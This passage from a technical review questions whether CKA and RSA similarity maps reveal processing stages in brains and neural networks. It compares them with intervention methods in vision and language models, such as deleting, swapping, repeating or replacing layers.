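The same analysis gave the same order in two other sets of brain scans, but the profiles were flatter. The profiles were least distinctive when the images showed single objects with little background.

The study also proposes that visual information follows two routes from early visual areas, one towards regions for scene layout and the other towards lateral regions that respond to people and animals. Its diagram links regions according to how similarly they represent the images, with arrows pointing from regions best matched by shallower network layers to regions best matched by deeper ones. The paper states that these arrows don't show anatomy or causal direction. Because the depth gradient determined the arrows' directions,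 the diagram isn't separate evidence that the gradient follows the flow of processing.

Much of the match in the lateral regions may depend on the distinction between images that contain people or animals and images that don't. This was the main dimension that people's brains shared there, and removing it lowered the agreement between people by 30 percent. The same step lowered agreement by only 8 percent in early visual areas. A deep layer could match the lateral regions largely because it also separates animals from other things, or because it responds to something that often accompanies animals in photographs, the kind of confound that Dujmović and colleagues warn about.

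In transformers, how well a layer predicts brain activity can vary especially little with depth. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) used six convolutional networks and two vision transformers to predict EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, in ten people. Early and intermediate layers of both kinds of network predicted it about equally well. Predictions from the convolutional networks' deeper layers were much worse, while the transformers' last layers still predicted well. The result depended on which activations the researchers used, because pooling the image patches into one vector weakened the transformers' predictions.

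CORnet-S, one of the convolutional networks, has parts named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. Its IT part predicted the EEG about as poorly as the deepest layers of the other convolutional networks did. The name therefore doesn't guarantee that the part resembles IT, though this isn't a direct test of the resemblance because EEG mixes signals from many brain areas.

### Receptive-field size as a simpler cause

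Even a real, steep gradient can have a simple cause, such as a difference in spatial scale. Suppose every layer of a network performs the same operation, replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours. The image gets blurrier with depth, and the width of the blur grows with the square root of the number of layers. If one brain area averages brightness over a small window and matches layer 2 perfectly, an area that averages over a window twice as wide will match layer 8. The best-matching layers are in order, but the two areas do the same thing at different scales, and each could compute its averages directly from the image, without input from the other.

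Nonaka and colleagues found evidence for the role of scale by training versions of a seven-layer network whose designs differed only in the width of the sixth layer's filters. The widths ranged from one to six positions, and at six, each unit in that layer received input from the whole previous layer. As the filters got wider, the network's brain hierarchy score rose and the sixth layer's best matches moved towards higher visual areas. However, the other layers could also have learned different things during training.

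St-Yves and colleagues tested whether a model of the visual areas needs anything more than this growth in scale. They separated three meanings of "hierarchy":

- In a compositional hierarchy, later areas need more nonlinear processing steps than earlier ones.
- In an entailment hierarchy, the features of earlier areas are necessary ingredients for those of later areas.
- In an integration hierarchy, later areas combine information from larger parts of the image.

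They trained networks to predict brain activity directly, using 213,000 trials from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes. One network had a single chain of layers that predicted V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The other had four unconnected branches, one per area. The model for each voxel could draw on every layer of its branch, so either network could have learned any of the three hierarchies. They also ran the tests on AlexNet, which had been trained to classify objects.

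To test for a compositional hierarchy, they measured how much of the prediction depended on the lower half of the layers. To test for entailment, they froze the layers that had learned to predict one area and trained only a new output step to predict another. If V4 depends on the features of V1, layers trained on V4 should also predict V1 well, while layers trained on V1 should predict V4 less well. They summarised the results in an index that is 1 for strict entailment and 0 for none.

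| Model | Share due to lower layers only, V1 | Share due to lower layers only, V4 | Entailment index | Receptive fields grow from V1 to V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 60% | about 30% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Single chain | about 60% | about 30% | 0.9 | Yes |
| Separate branches | about 75% | over 90% | 0.3 | Yes |

The network with separate branches had little or no hierarchy of the first two kinds, but it predicted brain activity just as well. Neither network had an advantage in V1 to V3, and in V4 the branched network did better on 68 percent of voxels. Its larger number of adjustable weights may have helped it, but neither design had a clear advantage when St-Yves and colleagues made their capacities equal.

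Their explanation is that when a network's layers form a single chain, units in deeper layers receive input from more of the image. The network therefore places brain areas with large receptive fields in its deeper layers, and the other two kinds of hierarchy follow. An ordered match between such a network and the brain may thus reflect receptive-field size and the network's own wiring.

The result covers only V1 to V4 and leaves out IT, where a long series of processing steps seems most likely to matter. The best models failed to explain at least 22 percent of the variance that a perfect model could predict. The two networks' predictions were also highly correlated, so more precise recordings might show that one predicts better. St-Yves and colleagues also applied the entailment test to the brain data and got an index of 0.0, but they caution that noise makes this hard to interpret.

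They point out that the branched network is wrong as a model of the brain's wiring. Removing its V1 branch would leave the other three branches unchanged, whereas inactivating the real V1 greatly reduces activity in the areas after it. The two networks fit the recordings about equally well, and only the intervention shows which one has the right kind of dependence between areas.

### Feeding brain activity into a network

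Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a stricter test than correlation, a form of model stitching in which a brain supplies the input to a network's later layers. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, the network should still recognise the object when activity from that area replaces the layer's activations.

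They used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, and three existing sets of recordings. Two were human brain scans, one with 1,916 images and the other with 1,200, and the third came from electrodes in V4 and IT of two macaques viewing 3,200 images. For each area and layer, they fitted a linear map from brain activity to the layer's activations. They then applied the map to brain activity for new images and fed the result into the remaining layers. For the human data, they scored how well the network identified the objects. The macaque images didn't fit the network's categories, so they measured how much the output produced from brain activity differed from the network's output for the image itself.

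In all three datasets, activity from every area, even V1, produced the best recognition when it entered the network at later layers. When Sexton and Love ran the usual regression analysis on the macaque data, they got the familiar order, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT. The same recordings therefore support two different assignments, depending on whether the test measures any shared variance or whether the activity lets the network do its task.

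One objection is that the recordings may be too poor to drive early layers, which need fine detail about the image. Sexton and Love reply that data too poor to drive a layer can't establish a correspondence with it either. The method also doesn't always favour late layers. When they replaced brain activity with 1,200 numbers summarising the image's pixels, the earliest layers worked best. Noise they added to a layer tended to shrink in later ones, which counts against the worry that early errors might grow on the way through the network.

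These replies address the idea that the method is biased whatever the data, but they are less convincing about V1 itself. The pixel summary contains no measurement noise, while a voxel combines the activity of many neurons and loses much of the detail needed to match an early layer. Matching a late layer depends mainly on information about the kind of object, which can survive in coarser data. The macaque electrodes avoid this blurring, but none were in V1. So the experiment is decent evidence that early areas carry some information about objects, and weaker evidence that V1 resembles a late layer more than an early one.

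Sexton and Love suggest that IT sends this information back to earlier areas. To test this, they divided the macaque recordings into 10-millisecond steps and checked whether activity in V4 or IT helped to predict later activity in the other. Overall firing showed V4 predicting IT first. When they instead measured how well the activity could drive the network, IT predicted V4 first, and the influence later ran both ways. This fits a first sweep forward followed by feedback, although a third area that drives both at different delays could also produce the pattern. If they are right, one area can belong to an early stage at one moment and a late stage shortly afterwards, and a single best layer can't represent both.

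### Areas that match a layer equally well

Two brain areas can resemble the same layer and still respond to different things. In the earlier example of four photographs, the object unit and the setting unit each resembled the layer that held both features, although the two units had nothing in common. An analyst who compared each unit only with that layer would assign both units to it.

Toneva, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain*, studied this problem with simulated brain areas. The analyst's model captured only some properties of the stimulus they generated. They varied how far two areas responded to the same captured properties, from not at all to completely. The RSA score between each area and the model stayed the same throughout, as did the score between the two areas.

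The comparison with the model stayed flat because each area always responded equally strongly to the properties the model captured, whether or not the other area responded to the same ones. The comparison between areas stayed flat because, as they shared less of their response to the captured properties, the simulation made them share more of their response to the missed ones. The total stayed the same, and RSA can't separate the two sources. This balance is artificial, but the simulation proves that an RSA score can stay steady while what two areas have in common changes completely.

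Toneva and colleagues propose a more direct check, which fits a model to predict the first area's responses from the stimulus, then tests how well those predictions match the second area's responses. In the simulation, the match improved as the two areas responded to more of the same properties captured by the model. They also applied the check to two sets of scans from people watching films, one with 90 participants and one with 6. A language model's representations predicted responses in 34 of 55 language regions in both sets, but only some pairs of those 34 responded similarly to the properties that the representations captured. The same check would work on two layers of one network.

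Similarity scores can also miss how a task is divided among the units within an area or layer. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For some, they added a penalty that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 percent of digits correctly. When each kind was compared with the ordinary networks over 20 training runs, the average CKA was 0.976 for both, and the RSA scores were 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.961 for specialised ones. But a measure that compares how the units' responses relate to one another was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.502 for specialised ones.

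This result is partly expected, since RSA and CKA are meant to ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn mixed units into specialised ones without changing the distances between inputs. The networks did behave slightly differently. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary ones were 31.8 percent accurate and the specialised ones 28.2 percent. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their measure identifies the circuits that cause a network's output, so a low score on it doesn't prove that the computation is different.

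In their analysis of mouse recordings, a well-chosen 5 percent of the neurons in both the retina and V1 was enough to bring RSA and CKA similarity to the full population close to the maximum. A layer could therefore score highly against an area by resembling only a small part of it, and the score would be little evidence about the other neurons.

### What carries over to networks studied alone

The wiring, the timing and the effects of inactivating V1 would still support an ordered ventral stream even if every match between layers and areas turned out to reflect receptive-field size. There is usually no such independent evidence when someone divides a network into stages using its similarity map.

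A network's wiring and timing don't show where one processing stage ends and the next begins, although researchers know both exactly. In a plain chain, each layer takes its input from the previous layer and runs immediately after it. This establishes the order of the layers but gives no reason to draw a border after layer 4 instead of layer 5. Neuroscientists had drawn the borders between the brain's visual areas before the comparison began, and Nonaka and colleagues' redrawn regions show how much the result depends on those borders.

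Matching a network's layers to brain areas doesn't show where one processing stage in the network ends and the next begins. In Güçlü and van Gerven's network, the average best-matching layers for V1 and V2 were half a layer apart, so the border between those areas doesn't correspond to a border between two layers. Contravariance theory doesn't locate the borders between stages either.

The search for simpler causes does carry over to language models. In a convolutional network, the area of the image that can affect each unit grows steadily with depth, and an analyst can build a comparison network in which little else changes, such as one that repeatedly blurs the image. In a language model, the amount of surrounding text that has influenced each token's vector may play a similar role. If that amount alone reproduces the order of the layers or the segments on a map, there is no need to assume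 a series of different operations.

The inactivation experiments are the easiest part of the brain evidence to reproduce in a network. Experimenters can silence V1 in only a few animals and for short periods, but anyone with a network's weights can switch off each layer in turn, on as many inputs as they like, and measure the effect on the output.

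## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Every layer of a transformer has the same design and adds its output to the residual stream, so a trained model still runs, without retraining, if someone deletes a layer, swaps two layers or runs one twice. These changes show what happens to the model's output, which no similarity map can show. But they don't all test the same thing, and a layer can pass one test and fail another.

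### What each intervention tests

Suppose a model normally runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Intervention | New order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting layer 3 | 1, 2, 4 | Does the output depend on this layer? |
| Replacing layer 3 with layer 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | Can another layer's weights do the job in this position? |
| Interchanging layers 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | Does the order of the two layers matter? |
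| Repeating layers 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | Does a second pass help or harm? |

Researchers measure the effect as a change in accuracy, or as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models.

Interchange is easy to misread. If layer i adds gᵢ(x) to a stream x, then running layer i before layer j gives

x + gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(x + gᵢ(x))

and the opposite order gives

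x + gⱼ(x) + gᵢ(x + gⱼ(x))

The two results are equal whenever neither layer's update depends on what the other has added, even if the layers have nothing in common. In the four-photograph example, one layer might write the object into an empty unit and the next might write the setting into another, with both reading from the original image. Swapping these layers doesn't change the result, but deleting either one or replacing it with the other loses a feature.

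If one layer can replace another without harming the output, that is better evidence that the two perform the same operation, as long as deleting the replaced layer does some harm. If the output doesn't depend on that layer, almost any substitute that adds little will look adequate. Two layers that each double y pass this test, because either can replace the other but deleting one halves the final strength of y.

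Repeating a layer is harder to interpret than deleting or swapping layers. If a layer only sets negative values to zero, running it a second time has no effect, although deleting it might be disastrous. If a layer doubles its input, the second pass changes the output even though the layer does exactly what it did on the first.

If deleting, swapping or repeating a layer damages performance, the layer may have been doing something necessary, or the change may have given later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training. A harmless deletion is also ambiguous, because later layers can partly compensate for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair.

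### Four proposed stages in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, except when the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one.

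Without its first layer, a model spreads its probability over a very large number of tokens. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into its initial vector. From these results and several other kinds of evidence, they propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion and interchange are very harmful; attention is concentrated on nearby tokens |
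| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes for word meaning improve, but next-token predictions hardly do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the predictions narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and tokens that no longer fit | Suppression neurons become common and feed-forward outputs grow |

A prediction neuron raises the probability of a particular set of tokens, and a suppression neuron lowers it. Lad and colleagues identified both from the weights alone, by calculating how each neuron's output would change the score of every token in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons start to appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 percent of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

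The evidence for feature engineering comes from a probe that judges whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probe was most accurate in the middle layers, but applying the model's output step to those layers gave very uncertain next-token predictions. The information was therefore present before the model had turned it into a prediction.

The deletion results alone support a simpler account, in which models are fragile at the start, robust in the middle and, in some cases, fragile at the end. The proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling falls within the robust middle, and the evidence for it comes mainly from neuron counts and intermediate predictions.

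One intervention result does point to a change there. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared what each module added to the stream before and after a swap. In the part of the network they assign to feature engineering, a feed-forward module's output in its new position was more like that of the module it had replaced than its own usual output. About halfway through the network, this resemblance dropped sharply, and feed-forward modules mostly produced the same output in either position. This is decent evidence that the later modules are more specialised, although it comes from only two models.

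They tested the sharpening stage by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks from the second half of the network made the final predictions more confident, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth also improved some benchmark scores. So late layers seem to narrow the predictions. The experiment can't show whether they do this by removing obsolete features, as the name of the stage implies.

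The 2025 revision of the paper adds CKA maps that show blocks in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, and cites these blocks as a sign that neighbouring layers share a computation. But Lad and colleagues identified the four stages from the interventions, probes and neuron counts, and they describe the boundaries as approximate. Several stages may overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may follow different paths, so their account doesn't predict four cleanly separated squares on a CKA map.

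### Removing the layers that look redundant

Similarity is commonly used to find layers that a model can do without. The reasoning is that removing a layer should do little harm if its output closely resembles its input. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared this approach with choosing layers based on interventions.

Garcia measured how much the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, changed when one layer was replaced with another or the two were swapped, using pairs at most three positions apart. Swapping produced a KL divergence below 0.10 for 18 of the 102 pairs, while replacement never did. Many middle layers of this model can therefore run in a different order but can't replace one another, which argues against describing the middle as one operation repeated many times.

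The gap between replacement and interchange scores seems to be learned. In Pythia-410M, the average gap grew about 7.5-fold over training.

Garcia then deleted the layers that each method rated most redundant and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard metric of prediction error on text.

| Basis for choosing layers | One layer deleted | Rise in perplexity | Three layers deleted | Rise in perplexity |
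|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 17 | 2.5% | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Cosine between input and output | 17 | 2.5% | 7, 11, 17 | 20.3% |
| Random draw | 10 | 6.6% | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% |
| CKA | 7 | 9.6% | 7, 9, 17 | 24.3% |
| Replacement | 32 | 11.2% | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |

Deleting the single layer chosen by CKA did nearly four times as much damage as deleting the one chosen by interchange. With three layers, it did more than twice as much. Deleting randomly chosen layers also did less damage than deleting CKA's choices in both cases. Each case had only one random draw, so this doesn't show that CKA is worse than chance, but CKA had no visible advantage. The interchange figure for three layers, 10.2 percent, is low partly because all three came from one favourable region. When the three layers chosen by interchange were spread more widely, the damage was 15.3 percent, still well below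 CKA's figure.

CKA was somewhat informative. Across all the layers of Qwen3-8B, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the damage done by deleting a layer, compared with 0.57 for interchange and 0.78 for replacement. Strangely, replacement had the highest correlation but led to the worst choices of layers to delete. A score can rank most layers well and still be wrong about the few that do the least damage when deleted, which are the only ones that matter for choosing deletions. The correlations also came from a separate run that measured the damage on just ten text samples.

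Layer 7's position may help explain why CKA mistakenly chose it first. It comes immediately after layer 6, one of the most important layers in the model, since deleting layer 6 raised perplexity by 73.9 percent. If layer 6 creates an extreme token, as a single layer does in the related Qwen3-4B, CKA would be close to 1 across layer 7 whatever that layer did to the other tokens. Recomputing the CKA scores without the extreme tokens would test this explanation.

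Interchange isn't a reliable guide in every model either. On Llama-3.1-8B, interchange and replacement selected different layers to delete, but the damage was almost the same, at 9.2 percent for one layer and about 40 percent for three. Deleting a random draw of three layers also caused 40.4 percent damage. A method that measured the damage from deleting layers, and re-evaluated the remaining layers after each deletion, reduced this to 28.3 percent. Choosing layers by the cosine between their input and output caused 489.5 percent damage, because it selected layers 2, 3 and 5.

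The effects of deleting individual layers also don't simply add up. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent, a total of 17.0. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 percent. Claims about stages concern whole runs of layers, and single deletions can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on a run.

Two layers that do well on replacement may still compute their results differently. Layers 4 and 5 were the best match in GPT-2 Medium, with a KL divergence of 0.036, but averaging their weights to merge them raised perplexity by 677 percent.

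### Why a small change can be essential

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that the layer that changes its input least can be indispensable. They score a layer by taking one minus the cosine between each token's vector before and after the layer, then averaging over tokens. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any tiny positive score, they construct a transformer that answers every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Deleting that layer makes every answer wrong.

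In this construction, the critical layer makes a small change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer. Deleting the critical layer removes the change that the later layers would amplify. CKA can also miss such a layer, because it stays close to 1 when a layer adds a weak feature in a previously unused direction.

To find out how often this matters in practice, they deleted each of 28 middle layers in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output correlated with the loss of accuracy at −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative, as expected, because removing a layer that changes its input less should reduce accuracy less, but those for Mistral and OLMo are weak.

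The paper also reports that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because a ranking that was off by one everywhere would be wrong in every case but still very useful. With 28 layers, a random ranking would be wrong about 96 percent of the time. The share of cases with substantial errors, 53.6 percent, is more informative.

A similarity score can greatly underestimate a layer's importance. OLMo's layer 16 is nearly irrelevant by this measure, but deleting it lowers accuracy by 66 percent on average across the ten datasets. On one set of science questions, accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.

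The effect of deleting a layer on accuracy also depends heavily on the task, while the similarity scores hardly change between tasks. Deleting OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41 percent on a mathematics dataset and by about 1 percent on a programming one. Deleting Mistral's layer 23 improved accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25 percent but lowered it by about 6 percent on the programming dataset. Two tasks can therefore have nearly the same similarity map but depend on different layers, so a claim that a layer belongs to a stage should specify the task.

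### Similar layers that depend on their order

If neighbouring layers in a bright square do much the same work, swapping them should do little harm. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied both similarity and interventions in six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows.

CKA and cosine maps showed clear blocks in four of the six models, all but TabICL and the first version of TabPFN. *When Does Depth Help?* describes broad ranges of high CKA in TabICL, so what counts as a clear block is partly subjective. Yet the tabular models were more sensitive to swapping layers than language models are, so high similarity between layers evidently doesn't guarantee that their order is unimportant.

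Balef and colleagues found a possible reason by training probes (classifiers) on the activations of one layer and testing them on another. Probes trained on an early layer worked better on later layers than probes trained on a later layer worked on earlier ones. One would expect this if the layers form a running sum, which can produce a block without any stages, and if later layers need some of the features that earlier ones add.

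Balef and colleagues also trained a new model that runs a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer model with 20 percent of the parameters. Repeating one operation can therefore solve the task, but the new model was trained to work this way, so its performance isn't evidence that the original model's six layers all do the same job. According to earlier work they review, repeating a single layer severely degrades performance in language models trained in the usual way.

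Sensitivity to layer order doesn't rule out a stage either. A distinct operation can take several steps that must run in sequence, in which case swapping two layers within the stage would do a lot of damage. It is more useful to compare changes within a segment with changes across its boundary, as Jacobs and colleagues did by swapping layers in DINOv2.

### Boundaries found by both methods

The best example of agreement in a language model comes from Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They obtained a next-token distribution from every layer of Qwen3-8B and compared every pair by KL divergence. Separately, they deleted or repeated every possible run of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

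Both analyses found boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when a run of deleted or repeated layers spanned layer 6. Layers from 25 onwards resembled one another, and deleting them had little effect on accuracy. Repeating layers 18 to 22 increased accuracy the most.

Garcia's experiment on the same model also supports the boundary at layer 6, since deleting that layer severely reduced performance. The experiment used a different intervention, a different outcome measure and ordinary text instead of exam questions, so it is good evidence that something important happens there.

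The evidence for a boundary at layer 25 is weaker. In Garcia's data, layers 25 and 26 were the easiest of the tested pairs to interchange, which is unexpected at the edge of a stage, although both may lie just inside it. Deleting layers 28, 31 and 32 also raised perplexity by 48.1 percent, so the late layers still affect the output. A likely explanation is that the model's choice of letter on multiple-choice questions is mostly fixed by layer 25, while later layers still adjust the exact probabilities of words in ordinary text. If so, the boundary marks where one kind of answer stops changing, and measuring a different outcome could move the boundary or remove it.

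This agreement is also weak evidence about CKA, because Westerhoff and colleagues compared predictions. Such a measure is closer to accuracy than CKA is, since it ignores any difference that the output step doesn't use. They describe their result as correlational and based on one model and one benchmark.

Repeating layers can appear to improve a model by chance. A 36-layer model has 666 possible runs of consecutive layers, and the best of 666 noisy measurements will usually show an improvement even if repetition does nothing. A gain may also have little to do with reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues examined a system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. Under its original setup, the system improved scores only by repairing the format of the model's answers, and using one fixed choice of layers for every question worked better. When a search found a combination of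 skips and repeats that corrected a wrong answer, undoing a single skip or repeat usually brought the error back.

### Do the best layers to repeat lie in a CKA segment?

Westerhoff and colleagues tried repeating layers after David Ng reported in a 2026 blog post that running a block of layers twice, without retraining, could raise a model's scores. Ng also measured how repeating different blocks of consecutive layers in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, affected its accuracy on mathematics questions. Repeating the best block raised accuracy by 4.91 percent, and 25 blocks gave at least 95 percent of that gain.

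CKA can be compared with this map directly. Clustering the CKA scores from the model's answers to 100 school mathematics problems gives a long middle segment, layers 19 to 49. Thirteen of the 25 best windows (52 percent) lie entirely inside it. This agreement between the similarity map and the intervention is less impressive after accounting for how many windows would lie there by chance.

A 64-layer model has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 windows of two or more layers. The segment has 31 layers, so it contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 of them, or 23 percent. About 6 of 25 random windows would lie inside the segment. If the windows were independent, 13 or more would lie inside it by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time.

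The 25 windows aren't independent, though. Two of the best cover layers 24 to 30 and 24 to 31, so if one helped, the other probably would too. If the 25 windows amount to five separate findings, three of them inside the segment, the probability of at least three falling there by chance is about 8 percent.

The base rate of 23 percent is also too low, because it counts very long windows that could never fit inside the segment. A window of eight layers has 57 possible positions, and 24 of them, or 42 percent, are inside the segment. The known good windows within the segment are 3 to 15 layers long, and for those lengths the base rate is 34 to 47 percent. With a base rate of 40 percent, 13 or more of the 25 windows would fall inside the segment by chance about 15 percent of the time, even if all the windows were independent. So the overlap is only slightly greater than chance would produce.

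Finding these windows also does not seem to require CKA. Five of the 13 are the windows 24–30, 24–31, 33–47, 35–47 and 41–43. All five also lie in the middle half of the network, layers 16 to 47, which can be marked out without recording any activations. The segment also depends on the grouping algorithm. A different algorithm applied to the CKA maps gives layers 34 to 50, which would contain only two of the five.

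Most of the remaining good windows form a second group, starting at about layers 5 to 10 and ending at about layers 15 to 20. They end close to the boundary that the clustering places between layers 18 and 19. Windows that cross this boundary conflict with the idea that a repeated block should stay within one segment. Windows that end by layer 18 lie in the opening segment, where the theory of a central reasoning stage gives no reason to expect an improvement.

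A fair test would fix the segment before looking at the accuracy scores, then slide a segment of the same length along the network and count the good windows inside it at each position. This keeps the windows' lengths and overlap intact. If layers 19 to 49 contained no more good windows than segments at nearby positions, the CKA boundaries would not have helped locate them.

### The first and last layers

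Similarity measures and interventions agree best at the first and last layers. Garcia tested replacement on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a KL divergence above 2.0, while most pairs among layers 3 to 12 were below 0.10. This matches the geometry of other language models, where the first and last layers rotate the activations much more than the layers between them. In the CKA clustering of Qwen3.6-27B, the final layer was also the last to join any group.

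Results for the last layer show why the type of intervention matters. In Lad and colleagues' GPT-2 models, swapping the last two layers left most predictions intact. In Garcia's GPT-2 Medium results, no other layer could replace the last one. These findings are compatible because the last layer may perform a function that no other layer can, but not need to be in the final position to perform it.

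Similarity scores identify the first and last layers of a network better than they locate the end of the fragile early region. Layers 2, 3 and 5 of Llama-3.1-8B looked the most redundant by the cosine similarity between their inputs and outputs, but removing them ruined the model's predictions. Agreement between similarity and the effect of deletion is also not very informative for the first and last layers, because their position is enough to predict that they are unusual. Hinostroza and colleagues left the first two and last two layers out of their correlations for this reason, calling them clear outliers that are trivially easy to identify as relevant. A similarity score can therefore look much more accurate when tested on a whole network than it is for the middle layers.

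Most published segments have at least one edge in the middle of the network, where a similarity map would be most useful if it worked. Interventions do reveal boundaries there. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, Garcia found two groups of largely interchangeable layers separated by layer 13, where replacement did far more damage. Lad and colleagues' CKA map of the same model also has blocks. Checking whether any of their edges falls at layer 13 would directly test whether CKA can detect a boundary that position alone wouldn't predict.

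## Replacing a group of similar layers with a simpler module

Deletions and swaps test only the layers that a network already has. Researchers can also cut a network into segments, train a simpler module to replace each one, and see whether the rebuilt network still works. If seven similar layers all perform the same operation, a single layer run seven times should be able to replace them.

### One shared layer per segment

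Jacobs and colleagues proposed that trained vision transformers have this kind of structure. Their block-recurrent hypothesis holds that a few distinct layers, each repeated several times in a row, can reproduce the whole network. Let hₗ(x) be the original network's activations for image x after l layers, and let ĥₗ(x) be the rebuilt network's activations at the same depth. The rebuilt network runs its first shared layer n₁ times, its second n₂ times, and so on. The hypothesis holds to within ε if, at every depth l,

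average over images of ‖hₗ(x) − ĥₗ(x)‖ ≤ ε

A surrogate (a trained stand-in) that reproduces only the final output does not meet this condition. The rebuilt network runs as many steps as the original, so it has fewer weights but requires no less computation. The definition sets no value for ε, so the hypothesis can hold more or less closely for a given network.

To test it, they built surrogates called Raptor. They found the segments with the cosine map and dynamic programme described earlier. They call this method max-cut because it groups similar layers by cutting where similarity is low. Each segment gets one shared layer, which they first train separately. At each step, the shared layer predicts the next state twice, once from the original network's activations and once from its own previous output. The weight on the first prediction falls to zero over the first five epochs, so the layer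 has to learn to predict well despite its own earlier errors. They then join the shared layers and train the whole chain to match all 12 layers of the original.

A linear classifier on the final activations of the original model, DINOv2, was 84.5 percent accurate on ImageNet. Raptor reached 81.2 percent with two shared layers (96 percent of the original's accuracy) and 83.0 percent with three (98 percent). A fourth added only 0.2 points. Raptor fell further short of DINOv2 at labelling every region of an image. Its overlap score was 39.6 with two shared layers and 43.0 with three, compared with 47.5 for DINOv2.

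Raptor's internal activations also match the original network's less closely than the classification results suggest. The cosine similarity between the two was mostly above 0.7, but at 0.7 about half of the original activation's squared length is orthogonal to Raptor's activation.

The earlier swaps in DINOv2 preserved accuracy within segments but not between them. They needed no training, so a flexible surrogate can't explain their results. However, layers in the same segment are also closer together. In the three-segment division, two layers from the same segment are 2.4 positions apart on average, and two from different segments are 5.5 apart. Jacobs and colleagues don't report matching the swaps for distance. A more informative test would compare replacing layer 7 with layer 6, from its own segment, and with layer 8, from the next, since both are one position away.

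### How much depends on where the cuts fall

Raptor's success could come from good boundaries or from the ability of a well-trained layer to imitate almost any run of layers. To test these explanations, Jacobs and colleagues used a 12-layer transformer that was 90.7 percent accurate on CIFAR-100. For each number of segments, they trained surrogates on the max-cut division, on ten random divisions into consecutive layers, and on ten that mixed layers from different depths. Max-cut often outperformed the random divisions by more than one standard deviation.

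That is a fairly modest advantage. If the random results follow a bell curve, about one random division in six would do as well. With two segments, random cuts are also easy to beat. A 12-layer network has only 11 places for a single cut, so ten different random cuts would cover every alternative to max-cut, including cuts after the first layer and before the last. Equal segments would be a harder baseline. They also ran this control only on CIFAR-100, so it doesn't show how much of the 96 percent on ImageNet depends on the boundary.

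Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, trained a network with no boundaries, a single layer repeated 12 times, to reproduce DINOv2's final activations. Its accuracy was 79.4 percent, or 94 percent of the original's. Raptor, with two shared layers, scored only 1.8 points higher, and the single layer did just as well on the region-labelling task (39.7 against 39.6). The comparison isn't exact, because Raptor also had to match the intermediate states, which is harder. But most of Raptor's accuracy evidently doesn't require dividing the network.

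The single-layer network also had a CKA map much like DINOv2's, in which similarity was high between neighbouring steps and declined with distance. But Bulat and colleagues did find a sign of a real change partway through DINOv2. When they matched each step of the single-layer network to the most similar layer of DINOv2, the matches never went past layer 7, where max-cut places its most stable boundary.

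They then let the feed-forward weights vary with depth by mixing several stored sets. Different sets dominated over different runs of steps, and these runs resembled Raptor's segments although nothing in the training specified them. Unbroken runs were likely anyway because the mixture varied smoothly with depth, but their positions are some evidence for the segments. With eight sets, accuracy rose to 83.9 percent and the matches reached layer 12.

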